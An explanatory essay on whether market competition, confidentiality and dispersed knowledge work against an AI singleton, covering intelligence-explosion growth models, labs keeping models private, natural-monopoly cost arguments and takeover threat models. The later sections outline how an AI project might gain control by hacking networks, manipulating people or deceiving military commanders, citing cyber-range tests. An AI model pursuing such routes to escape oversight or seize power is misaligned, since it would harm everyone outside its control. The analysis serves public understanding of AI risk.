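# Do market incentives work against an AI singleton?

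## What is an AI singleton, and how could markets stand in its way?

A singleton is a world order in which one agency has the final say over everyone else and no rival can threaten it. An AI singleton is one in which that agency is an AI system or a group of people who rule through an AI system. The word comes from set theory, where it means a set with only one member, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied it to the future of humanity in *What is a Singleton?* (2005).

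Markets give some reasons to think that an AI singleton will not emerge. Companies that sell AI compete with one another, their customers want to keep secrets from them, and much of the knowledge a business relies on is in its employees' heads. Each of these facts gives somebody a reason not to depend on one dominant AI. Whether these reasons could prevent a singleton, as opposed to a monopoly, depends on what a singleton is.

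### Bostrom's definition

According to Bostrom, a singleton's top agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy. It can also effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A government that ruled every country on Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a superintelligent machine (one far more capable than any human) whose plans nobody else could thwart. If all sufficiently advanced cultures came to accept the same basic values, they would together count as one agency in his broad sense. A moral code that required its followers to favour one another might also count, once it had enough followers that everyone else found it worthwhile to join. All of these arrangements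 could solve global coordination problems, which are situations such as arms races, in which every party would gain if all held back but no party can safely hold back alone.

A singleton can also leave a great deal alone. Bostrom compares it with a liberal democratic state, which contains a wide variety of independent agents pursuing their own goals. A superintelligent machine in charge might enforce only a few background conditions, such as basic security, and be almost undetectable in daily life. LessWrong's *Singleton*, a glossary entry on an online forum where people discuss AI risk, adds that the variety of agents would exist only within strict limits. Thousands of firms could trade, compete and run different AI systems under a singleton, so a lively AI market is not in itself evidence against one. Whether a singleton exists depends on whether any participant could resist the agency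 at the top.

The singleton hypothesis is the claim that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom regards it as an open question but thinks it is more likely true than not. People have organised themselves on ever larger scales, from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies, and he extrapolates this trend to a single top level. He also thinks that better surveillance, lie detection and AI could make a singleton easier to create, and that a catastrophe such as a major war could build support for one. The obstacles he mentions are cryptography, which could hamper singletons that depend on strong central control, and resistance from people who judge the downsides and risks too great, but he does not mention commercial incentives.

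Bostrom's hypothesis is hard to test because it has no deadline and the singleton need not be an AI. A democratic world republic founded in a thousand years would also confirm it, so market incentives could permanently rule out an AI singleton without making Bostrom wrong. The online textbook AI Safety Book covers the narrower case of an AI singleton, which it defines as an AI with decisive and lasting power over all other AIs and all humans. According to the textbook, a monopoly over AI development, a fast takeoff (a very rapid rise in AI capability) and incentives to capture power all make an AI singleton more likely, while decentralised development makes one less likely. Markets matter because buyers and sellers strongly influence whether development stays decentralised.

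### Popular models, dominant firms and singletons

Debates about AI and power often confuse three situations: most people use the same model, one firm dominates the market, or one agency has grown so strong that nobody can challenge it. Only the third is a singleton.

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which developers set by training the model on data. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), describes a short window before a model becomes "sub-frontier", competition emerges and profit margins shrink. Many developers keep their weights private and sell access to their models over the internet. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Some are small enough for a personal computer. Willison ran one, Qwen 3.8 27B, on his laptop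 in November 2026.

Suppose nine in ten office workers use the same open-weight model. Thousands of companies run copies on their own machines, adjust them as they like, and pay the developer nothing. The developer cannot switch those copies off, so the model's popularity gives it little power over anyone.

Suppose the popular model is closed and its maker sells nine-tenths of all AI services. That firm can raise its prices, and its customers may have no alternative. But it still has to pay taxes, obey courts, and buy chips and electricity from other companies, and a government can forbid it to sell. The United States did something similar in 2026, when it put export controls on the latest models from Anthropic, a leading American developer, and then lifted them. The technology analyst Evans (2026) concluded that access to the best American models depended on who had the most influence in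 the White House that week. A firm with nine-tenths of the market would be in a stronger bargaining position than Anthropic was, but as long as it had to bargain with officials at all, it would lack the power to prevent threats to its own supremacy.

A singleton may need no customers. A laboratory inside a company or an army could build a system far ahead of all others and use it to design weapons and sabotage rival laboratories. If it never offered the system for sale, its market share would stay at zero. Bostrom's note describes this route in general terms, with an agency using a decisive technological lead to keep others from catching up. Such a lead is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, which Koichi Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, defines as having effective countermeasures against every possible move by an opponent. How far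 market incentives could restrain the laboratory depends on what it still has to buy, borrow or earn from other people.

The most common alternative to a singleton in this debate is a multipolar outcome, a lasting state in which several independent AIs, or several powers equipped with AI, hold each other in check. Having several AI companies is not enough, since they might all answer to the same authority. Takahashi distinguishes two ways the world could end up with many AI powers. In his multipolar scenario, a singleton is technically possible, but something outside the machines, such as an international treaty, keeps every contender from becoming one. A later upset could still produce a singleton. In his ecosystem scenario, machine intelligence runs into limits before any system can get far enough ahead to become a singleton, and many interdependent AIs coexist.

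### The market counter-incentives

A market counter-incentive is a reason for buyers or sellers to avoid relying on one dominant AI. The case against an AI singleton draws on competition, confidentiality and the fact that useful knowledge is scattered.

A developer that hopes to become unchallengeable has to stay ahead for some time, but competition shortens leads. A profitable lead draws money and talented staff to rivals. Customers who can switch easily go to whichever supplier is best this month, and their payments help it to overtake. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* predicts that the race will stay fierce because the labs will find it difficult to lock customers in. Evans (2026) wrote in July that the top handful of labs had been overtaking each other every month or two since the start of 2025, and that none had a sustainable lead. *Strategic Competition and Convergence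 in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) reports that the frontier grew more crowded, and usage more dispersed across developers, even as each developer kept its own relative strengths. Those differences give buyers some reason to use several developers. Buyers also gain from having a second supplier because a sole supplier can charge what it likes. If all this holds, no project gets far enough ahead, for long enough, to turn commercial success into control. The argument assumes that AI is not a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more could.

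Confidentiality limits what an AI supplier can learn from its customers. When an employee corrects an AI's draft of a contract or a repair plan, the correction reveals something about how the company works. A supplier that stored every customer's corrections could combine them in one shared model (pooled learning), and any competitor that subscribed would benefit. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, warned in July 2026 that this knowledge leaks "trace by trace, correction by correction", as ITPro reported. At Davos that January, he had argued for "firm sovereignty", as recorded in Digital Watch's *Conversation with Satya Nadella, CEO of Microsoft*. He meant a company's ability to embed its tacit knowledge (know-how that people use but cannot easily put into words) in models that it controls. Alex Karp, the head of the software company Palantir, said that business customers were privately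 "livid" about their AI vendors. Fortune (2026) judged Nadella a bit self-serving, and Palantir sells software to the same customers, but a company can share their worry whatever their motives. It can ask for zero data retention, a contract term under which the supplier keeps no record of inputs and outputs, or it can run a model on its own machines. If enough companies do so, no single system accumulates the working knowledge of the whole economy.

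The argument from scattered knowledge would apply even if nobody had secrets. It comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek's case against central planning, which the AI company Thinking Machines revived in July 2026. The company wrote that central planning fails because productive knowledge is "tacit, local, fleeting, and held privately" by the people who acquired it at work, and that a central AI would have the same difficulty gathering it, however intelligent it was. The economist Don Boudreaux, who blogs as DBx (2026), quoted the passage approvingly and added that AI can no more replace markets than an abacus can. A mechanic who can hear that a particular pump is about to fail may be unable to explain how, and the pump will sound different after the next repair. An AI adapted by the mechanic's own workshop should therefore do such jobs better than a distant general one, and buyers should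 prefer it. Thinking Machines' *The Future Worth Building Is Human* adds that a lab with a single model for every customer benefits by absorbing what makes each user distinct, whereas a lab that builds AI for customers to customise does better when they stay distinct. The company's own business is of the second kind. In Takahashi's terms, rivalry and secrecy would hold a contender back from outside, as in the multipolar scenario, while scattered knowledge would limit what any single system could do, which is closer to the ecosystem.

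### What AI researchers expected in 2019

Researchers made versions of the competition argument before today's AI market existed. Emerj, a firm that studies the use of AI in business, interviewed 32 researchers with PhDs about the singularity, a hypothetical event in which computers become more intelligent than humans. Emerj's *Will Artificial Intelligence Form a Singleton* reports their answers on whether AI would unite or fragment as it developed. Emerj described a united world as one where a very powerful AI, or a group of AIs acting as a single agent, would direct world affairs. In its description of a fragmented world, many separate AIs would have competing goals or entirely different jobs.

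The article is undated, but two other pages place it around 2019. Dead Salmon Data's *The Singularity Called* (2019), a blog post of 18 February, mentions that Emerj had just published its survey on the timing of the singularity, the first part of the same series. AIMultiple's *When will singularity happen?* (2024), a review of such surveys, also dates the 32 interviews to 2019. The respondents therefore spoke more than three years before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

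Around 58% of respondents expected fragmentation and 21% expected unification, while the other 21% answered neither or both. The most common reason for expecting fragmentation was competition, broadly defined to include intellectual property, AIs competing for the same market, and rivalry between states. James Hughes, for example, thought it unlikely that a Chinese government AI would merge with a Google AI or a Russian one. Other respondents gave reasons less related to markets. Robin Hanson said that coordination is very hard, and that civilisation is learning it too slowly for AIs to coordinate easily on a global scale. Roger Schank argued that AI had always meant specialised systems, since most of a program's knowledge about horse races doesn't help it run a business. His argument is weaker now that general-purpose models handle both subjects.

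Eyal Amir, by contrast, expected market forces to favour centralisation. He thought attempts to democratise data were far behind what would likely be a "centralized winner-takes-all data hub", and he expected small companies to fail until only large ones remained. Emerj explained that one more user costs a software company almost nothing, so a service that is slightly better than the rest can take most of the market. The winner then holds more data than anyone else, keeps it from competitors, and uses it to train better AI. Emerj counted Amir's answer as a prediction of unification, but a market with only large companies is not yet a singleton in Bostrom's sense. One of those companies would still have to put itself beyond the reach of the others and of governments.

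The published percentages fit 24 answers, split 14, 5 and 5, but do not fit 32, so several interviewees apparently gave no answer that Emerj could count. If so, only four people, or 17% of all responses, gave competition as their reason. Even if Emerj had drawn 24 researchers at random, the true share expecting fragmentation could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 76%. But the respondents chose whether to reply, and *When Will We Reach the Singularity?* acknowledges that people who believed in the singularity may have been more likely to do so. Not all of them were AI specialists either, since Hanson is an economist and Hughes is a sociologist. The survey is good evidence that informed people held these arguments on both sides in 2019, but it does not reliably measure how opinion among AI researchers was divided.

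None of the respondents who expected AI to improve gradually, a path Emerj called "intelligence creep", foresaw unification. Emerj's explanation was that slow growth gives rival groups time to compete, adapt their institutions and make rules. In an intelligence explosion, where AI capability rises quickly, Emerj thought the front-runner would probably be considerably ahead of the others. So few respondents expected an explosion that we can't tell from the survey whether they also tended to expect a single winner.

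## How could one AI project gain control without winning the market?

An AI project could gain control without winning the market if its AI became good enough at research to build better successors, and those successors put the project so far ahead that nobody could stop it. The project would need money and chips to start, but its best AI might then be worth more as a researcher than as a product. Emerj's guess that an intelligence explosion would leave the front-runner well ahead comes from this reasoning. Robin Hanson, one of Emerj's respondents, has disputed it since 2008 because he thinks many projects contribute to AI progress and learn from each other.

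### How a lead could feed on itself

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual activities could design even better machines, since designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. He called the result an intelligence explosion. Researchers now speak of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, which then help to build theirs. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses the term whether AI does a little of this work or all of it.

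In *Hard Takeoff* (December 2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky explained why the loop might change the pace of progress. He compared it to owning bonds. If the owner keeps the same investment, the total return rises in a straight line, but if the owner uses the returns to buy more bonds, it grows exponentially. Human technology has grown roughly exponentially although the brains doing the research stayed the same. Yudkowsky thought it would be odd for that growth curve to keep its shape if the improving technology did the research itself. Progress would either peter out, because each improvement yielded too little to bring about the next, or accelerate violently, which he wrote as "FOOM". He thought a steady pace would require exactly the right degree of diminishing returns.

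He also saw a hint in human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their genetic material, yet only humans built a civilisation. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky guessed that one improvement in early human brains had led to another. General intelligence might therefore have a threshold past which a mind becomes far more powerful, although he said the evidence for this was light.

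In the comments on *Hard Takeoff*, one reader objected that the growth rate in Yudkowsky's equation can take any value, so the equation doesn't distinguish slow growth from fast. Yudkowsky argued in the same thread that people can keep up with only a narrow range of the possible speeds, so AI would probably improve either much more slowly or much faster than that. A reader answered that people would do all the work at first, and that even a very intelligent AI would depend on the human economy for parts for a while.

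Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) turned this claim about speed into a claim about power. Hanson quotes the main steps in a critical post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. In Bostrom's scenario, a single project builds a system that reaches human level and then passes the crossover, the point where the system contributes more to its own improvement than anyone else does. Later it matches the combined intellect of humanity. Bostrom thought this climb would more likely take minutes to years than decades or centuries. Other projects might be trying too, but he expected them to be years apart, as countries were in building nuclear weapons or rockets. If the climb takes a month and the second project is a year behind, the leader completes it alone. At some point the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage.

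The lead would not have to last long if the project used it to hold its rivals back. Unlike a market leader, which has to beat its rivals with every new product, the project would only have to disable them once. Bostrom thought that a singleton with good enough surveillance might then remain stable forever.

### Hanson's case for shared progress

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this on a shared blog in late 2008, and their posts became the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Both expected machine intelligence to transform the world. According to Häggström (2013), Hanson envisioned cheap software copies of human minds, which would quickly upend the labour market and the wider economy. Yudkowsky gave more weight to an AI that could improve itself until, within weeks or even hours, it was able to take over the world.

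Hanson asked readers to imagine a venture capitalist looking at the business plan of a firm called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are useful for improving one another. The firm may sell some minor patents, but it will keep its main improvements to itself and use them to make its own toolmakers more productive. It plans to continue until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. UberTool is a commercial version of the secretive laboratory, and Hanson wanted to know what would convince an investor that it had even a tiny chance of success.

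The nearest real example Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer. Engelbart never proposed to take over the world, but he saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools, and he set out to use those tools to make still better ones. In 1968 his team showed the public the first computer mouse, along with video conferencing and hypertext. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding, and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that a few key insights do not get a team very far, because most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

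Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak to be a fair test. He proposed a factor called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. A better mouse may have saved Engelbart's engineers some time, but it did not make them more intelligent, whereas a better AI would itself be more intelligent.

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed about much of the economics. Hanson listed factors that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. The lead grows if past wins help a firm win again, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It shrinks if firms need inputs from one another, if each can find its own niche, or if information about one firm's work leaks to the others. Yudkowsky accepted all of these factors and added more. Hanson put most weight on leaks. He observed that our form of life seems to have wiped out all others on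 Earth, but that farming and industry spread much more evenly, mainly because, he thought, information had come to leak more easily.

In his 2014 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson asked how one small project could improve software faster than the rest of the world combined. If better software makes it easier to write software, projects everywhere benefit. A project that isolates itself stops others from building on its gains, but it also gives up revenue that would help it grow. He also thought that "intelligence" is just a name for being good at many mental tasks, each of which needs its own well-made parts, so there is no single place to improve it. He compared this to someone in the year 1000 who had heard that industry was coming and that it involved iron and coal. That person might have pictured a blacksmith forging it as a weapon and ordering the whole city to bow down, but industry turned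 out to need thousands of inventions in thousands of places. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he similarly said that innovation in general consists mostly of many small steps, with an occasional larger one.

Some of this has aged badly. Hanson expected software to take centuries to rival human abilities, and he thought people were bad at writing software that makes more software. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. One training run can now improve a model at law, chemistry and programming together, which fits poorly with a picture of thousands of separately built parts. Hanson's claim that progress spreads has held up much better. Several companies can do such training runs, and the leading labs have kept overtaking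 one another. But people still directed most of that research, and if AI takes it over, a lead of a few months might matter more.

### What a three-month lead is worth

A simple model shows how. Let S stand for a project's capability, and suppose that it grows according to

dS/dt = S^k

The exponent k measures how strongly present capability speeds up further progress. If two projects follow the same curve three months apart, the follower always reaches the leader's present level three months later. The ratio between their capabilities can still change over time, in a way that depends on k.

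With k = 1, growth is exponential. If a constant multiplying S makes capability double every six months, a leader three months ahead is always 2^(3/6), or about 1.41, times as capable as the follower.

With k below 1, the ratio shrinks towards 1. For k = ½, capability grows with the square of time. The leader is 1.78 times as capable as the follower one year after starting from zero, 1.11 times after five years and 1.05 times after ten. The follower stays three months behind, but for practical purposes it catches up in capability.

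With k = 2, the solution is S = 1/(T − t), where T is the date at which the formula gives infinite capability. With time in years, the ratio is 1 + 0.25/(T − t).

| Time left before the leader's blow-up date | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 3 months | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 month | 12 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.01 years (under 4 days) | 100 | 3.8 | 26 |

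Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. A year before the blow-up date, the next doubling takes six months, as in the exponential example, so nobody could tell from that doubling alone which curve the leader was on. Rivals only three months behind could therefore be safe for years, then lose that safety within weeks.

The model also gives a rough answer to Hanson's question about outdoing the rest of the world. Suppose S measures how much research a project gets out of each chip, the leader owns a tenth of the world's AI chips, and everyone else is three months behind. The leader does more research than all the others together only once its S is more than 9 times theirs. With k = 2 this happens about 11 days before the blow-up date, and with k = 1 it never happens.

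These figures are illustrative. Nothing real becomes infinite, and Ord doubts that anyone working on such models expects it to. Such a curve might fit for a while and then flatten near some limit. In the model, the follower also learns nothing from the leader. Leaks of the kind Hanson describes would shorten the three months, and a follower with more chips could move along a steeper curve.

Ord's main criticism of such equations is that they leave out the generation time, the time an AI needs to help build its successor and hand over the work. Growth towards a blow-up date is possible only if the generation time falls rapidly towards zero. If training and testing a new model always takes at least a month, a follower three months behind is at most three generations behind, and the leader's advantage is whatever those three generations add. That advantage could still be large if each generation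 is much better than the last.

A project's lead can widen even if capability never becomes infinite in finite time. In one of Ord's examples, dS/dt = S log S, capability (S) grows faster than exponentially but stays finite at every date. With time in years and natural logarithms, a leader whose capability is 100 is 2.8 times as capable as a follower three months behind. When the leader's capability reaches 10,000, it is 7.7 times as capable as a follower still three months behind. For a fixed delay, this ratio rises as long as the percentage growth rate keeps rising. Ord therefore expects recursive self-improvement to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely, even if the runner-up stays only months behind.

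So the important question is whether k is above or below 1. Ord shows how economists break it down, drawing on a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues. Their measure of capability is efficiency, the amount of useful work an AI does per unit of computing power. More efficient AI amounts to a larger research workforce on the same chips. Two effects reduce the benefit. Researchers duplicate each other's work, so doubling their number multiplies output by only 2^λ, where λ is at most 1. Good ideas also become harder to find as people use up the easy ones, and the symbol β measures how quickly. With the number of chips held fixed, the exponent comes out as

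k = 1 + λ − β

It is above 1 if λ is larger than β, which means the extra AI researchers add more than is lost as easy ideas run out.

A lab could gather evidence on λ by doubling the AI labour on a research problem, while keeping the chips for experiments fixed, and measuring how much faster it got results. It could gather evidence on β by checking whether each further 10% gain in efficiency takes more work than the last. Outsiders could watch whether the time between equal gains shortens as AI does more of the research. They would have to allow for growing budgets, since capability bought with more chips would otherwise look like a high k. They would also need a sensible unit, because a benchmark score that rises in a straight line can reflect exponential growth in efficiency, and the two measures would give different exponents.

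Nobody had settled the matter by late 2026. Yudkowsky called it an open problem in his 2013 technical report on the economics of an intelligence explosion. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, partly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. We would expect a few months of faster progress if k were above 1, but larger budgets could also produce them. Amodei also says that no AI can yet build its successor, and then its successor's successor, without people. Until one can, the loop in the equation is only partly closed.

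### Models that nobody can buy

Market incentives act on AI that developers sell, but a developer can also keep its newest model private and use it for its own research. That model would have no customers who could switch to a competitor. Rivals couldn't use distillation, which means training their own models to imitate its answers, because they would never see those answers. Customers who keep their data secret would also do little to slow a model that learns mainly from the developer's own experiments.

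Leading developers held back strong models in 2026. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began to worry about what its Astra model could do while the model was still unreleased. In a notice about critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra could plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Its later safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend) that can block a model before internal use, so OpenAI evidently considers internal use a risk in its own right. In September it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

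Anthropic went further on 30 November. It had paused the general release of new advanced models until its safeguards caught up, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, and had put off training its next model for at least six weeks. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reported that smaller research projects inside the company continued. Both companies gave safety as their reason, and nothing suggests that either was preparing to seize power. But a developer that wanted to seize power would hold back its best models in the same way.

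Hanson thought isolation would deprive a project of revenue. By 2026, developers could avoid that by selling good models while keeping better ones to themselves. Anthropic released new models in September and early November, and customers could keep paying for those after it held back their successors. Their payments also fund its research, though it does not sell them the best results.

A project can still lose its lead while keeping its best model private. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches blog post, reports that Amodei wrote in October about an earlier model, Mythos, which Anthropic had held back from February to June. He said the delay had probably given up "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months. If having the best model had been enough to start a runaway, those four months should have lengthened the lead instead. This is some of the best evidence for Hanson's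 side, although it comes from a period when AI still needed people to direct its research, and Amodei's remark does not show how much Anthropic used the model internally.

Competition also works against Hanson's argument, because a lab that fears its rivals has good reason to use its best model in research as soon as it can, whether or not it ever sells the model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) therefore proposes a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. The government could also block dangerous training and internal use, as well as releases. Meanwhile, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for capabilities research, though it may use the model for safety and security work straight away.

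In Ord's terms, a waiting period sets a minimum generation time. With a 14-day wait, a leader can complete at most six generations in three months, and with a wait of 60 to 90 days it can complete only one. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that a 14-day wait applied to every improvement throughout the takeoff would postpone full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks. The 60-to-90-day rule would postpone it by about two months, though he stresses that his estimates for the longer wait are highly uncertain. Delaying one training run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research would continue in the meantime.

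Critics think the experiment is too small to matter. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposed that six more generations of Anthropic's models might be enough once self-improvement takes off, and six 14-day waits add up to only 12 weeks. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety and which as capabilities. Investors did not seem to mind the delays. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day of the announcement, although index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons. If shareholders tolerate a lab keeping its best model in-house, they are not much of a check on how the lab uses that model internally.

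### From capability to control

Even a project with 26 times its nearest rival's capability would have to turn that lead into power over people and territory. In an interview about national power, ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, Amodei compared very powerful AI to a country of 10 million Nobel-level experts in a data centre. These experts would have no bodies, but many people already act on behalf of someone they have never met. Amodei argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the experts could manipulate or pay large numbers of people, take over existing robots and self-driving cars, and design new robots.

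The best evidence is for hacking, which could give an AI access to money, machines and more computing power. Yudkowsky suggested in the 2008 debate that one AI might take over all the poorly defended computers on the internet and then defend them against other AIs. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported on how well models could break into a simulated company network called Zero Energy. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed.

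Unlike AISI's earlier test networks, Zero Energy had no planted way in. Each model had to gain administrative control of the fictional company's research systems. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools. A model first completed an easier AISI network only in April, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

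The test conditions favoured the attackers. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards against misuse. Automated security software was running, but no human or AI defenders were watching for intruders or responding to them. A Windows feature that protects login credentials was off, and the machines lacked recent security updates. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, which AISI had not intended. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users.

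Of these conditions, the lack of defenders most limits what AISI's result can tell us about a singleton. Safeguards may stop a criminal customer, but a lab that wanted to attack its rivals could switch them off, as AISI did. Money would hardly be an obstacle, since ten thousand runs at the median price would cost less than $2 million. But getting through a small hardened network when nobody is fighting back doesn't show that a frontier model could do the same against an alert security team, let alone stay inside thousands of networks at once while governments hunted for it.

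Other tests support both halves of this judgement. On real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges set by the security firm Irregular, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". AI agents have also attacked real organisations. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, an AI company, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion about a week before the disclosure. Amodei has warned that misaligned agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage within six to twelve months. That would be a disaster, but it would be less than 1% of the world's annual output and would leave governments and armies in place.

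Rivals can also use AI to defend themselves, because a model that can find a weakness for an attacker can also help the system's owner find and fix it. A lab with a three-month lead has about three months to use an attack before others can discover it independently, and less if they see it in use. These skills also spread to the public. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports that AISI thinks open-weight models may have comparable abilities in 2027. If k is well above 1, though, the leader might find new attacks faster than everyone else can repair their systems, and some systems take years to replace.

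Compute is another constraint. Copies of an AI run on chips in data centres, which are located in some country and draw power from its grid. That country's government can cut the power, or it can take over the laboratory and use the AI for its own purposes, in which case any singleton that followed would belong to the government. A project could try to get more computing power by hacking other people's machines, but the owners can unplug them once they notice.

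Building factories also takes time. Even a brilliant design for a robot or a weapon needs materials, machine tools and testing, and Hanson's blacksmith could not have built an industry alone even with perfect blueprints. Amodei's suggestion that AIs could pay people to do the physical work is plausible, but it brings the project back into the market, where it would need revenue and depend on suppliers who could refuse to serve it or report it to the authorities. The more a project has to build before it can act, the longer it depends on the ordinary economy.

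Armed forces are the hardest obstacle. Several states have nuclear weapons, some of them on submarines at sea, and a project would need to neutralise all of them at nearly the same time. Breaking into office networks would do little to disarm the submarines. A project inside a military would start with soldiers and weapons, but it would still face the other nuclear powers, and a state that is three months behind in AI can still launch its missiles. Superintelligent AI might find a way round this, perhaps by deceiving commanders or inventing a new defence. The 2026 tests did not measure either ability.

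## Do the costs of building AI favour a single supplier?

A laboratory that cannot seize power outright has to keep paying for chips, electricity and staff, mostly with money from customers or from investors who expect customers. If AI is a natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can serve all those customers at a lower cost than two, that firm's rivals might run out of money, leaving nobody strong enough to check it.

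### One firm's costs against two

The formal test compares costs. Let C(Q) be the lowest cost at which one firm can produce a quantity Q. The market is a natural monopoly if, however two firms divide Q into Q1 and Q2,

C(Q1 + Q2) < C(Q1) + C(Q2)

A cost function with this property is subadditive. The usual cause is a large fixed cost, which each firm pays once no matter how much it sells, so two firms pay it twice. Suppose training a model costs $1 billion and answering a query costs one cent.

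| Queries a year | Total cost with one firm | Total cost with two firms | Extra cost of the second firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | $2 billion | $3 billion | 50% |
| 1 trillion | $11 billion | $12 billion | 9% |
| 10 trillion | $101 billion | $102 billion | 1% |

One firm is cheaper in every row, so this market passes the formal test at any size. But the saving is always $1 billion, which hardly matters once demand is large.

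Limited capacity can remove the saving. Suppose each firm can get enough chips to answer 600 billion queries at one cent each, and every query beyond that costs it two cents. One firm answering a trillion queries now spends $15 billion, while two firms that split them equally spend $12 billion in total. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives the example of a ping-pong ball factory. Once the first factory is full, a second firm may be able to build the next one more cheaply than the first firm can.

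Anthropic ran into a limit like this in the third quarter of 2026. Demand outgrew the capacity it had booked, so it bought $5 billion of short-term computing at well above the price of its long contracts, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). A second supplier would relieve such a shortage only if it could get chips that the first could not. Dividing customers between two firms doesn't help if the whole industry is short of chips.

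Real firms tend to hit some limit as they grow, so hardly any market passes the formal test at every size. McNish (2026) argues that this has made natural monopoly a "unicorn", something described in theory but never found, and proposes a five-part test for regulators instead.

Even where one firm would be cheaper, a second may survive. It depends on the price. Two factories selling identical ping-pong balls will undercut each other until the price falls to the cost of making one more ball, and neither will earn back what it spent on its building. Anyone who foresees this won't build the second factory. In the AI example with a trillion queries, two identical suppliers that cut their price to one cent would lose $1 billion each, but at 1.2 cents both would break even. A market can therefore support roughly as many firms as

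(revenue − cost of serving customers) / fixed cost per firm

If customers pay $15 billion for those trillion queries, $5 billion is left after the cost of answering them, which is enough for five firms to each build a $1 billion model.

### The case for concentration

The legal scholars Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) argue in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* that parts of the AI supply chain are already highly concentrated. In an earlier passage quoted by Goldstein and Salib, Narechania argued that the average computing cost per query falls as a trained model answers more queries, which gives the biggest supplier the lowest costs. He also described a feedback loop in which more users provide more data, which improves the model and attracts more users. The first firm in a market gets fresh data from real customers before any competitor.

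*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024; published in *Economic Policy* in 2025) describes the costs in more detail. A developer pays a large fixed cost to train a general model and a smaller fixed cost to adapt it to each area of use. After that, each query costs little. Because the same general model can check code, edit text and plan holidays, a developer that already serves one industry can enter another for much less than a newcomer could. Skilled staff also prefer to work where there are plenty of chips and good colleagues, so a new lab has to pay them extra to move.

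Korinek and Vipra worry that the AI market could tip towards one or a few dominant firms, as markets for digital platforms did in the early 2000s. Many firms entered those markets and lost money for years, each hoping to outlast the others. In AI, users' reluctance to switch suppliers could help a dominant firm stay dominant. Korinek and Vipra also suggest that a commercial lead might grow through an "intelligence feedback loop", the self-improvement process that Ord and Yudkowsky analysed.

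Their other concern is vertical integration, where one company controls successive stages of production. A lab might merge with a chip designer or cloud company that supplies it, or with the maker of an office program or search engine that delivers its model to users. The combined company could then refuse to supply rival labs, or could keep their models out of its products. Integration can also benefit customers by lowering prices, since two separate companies would each add a profit margin.

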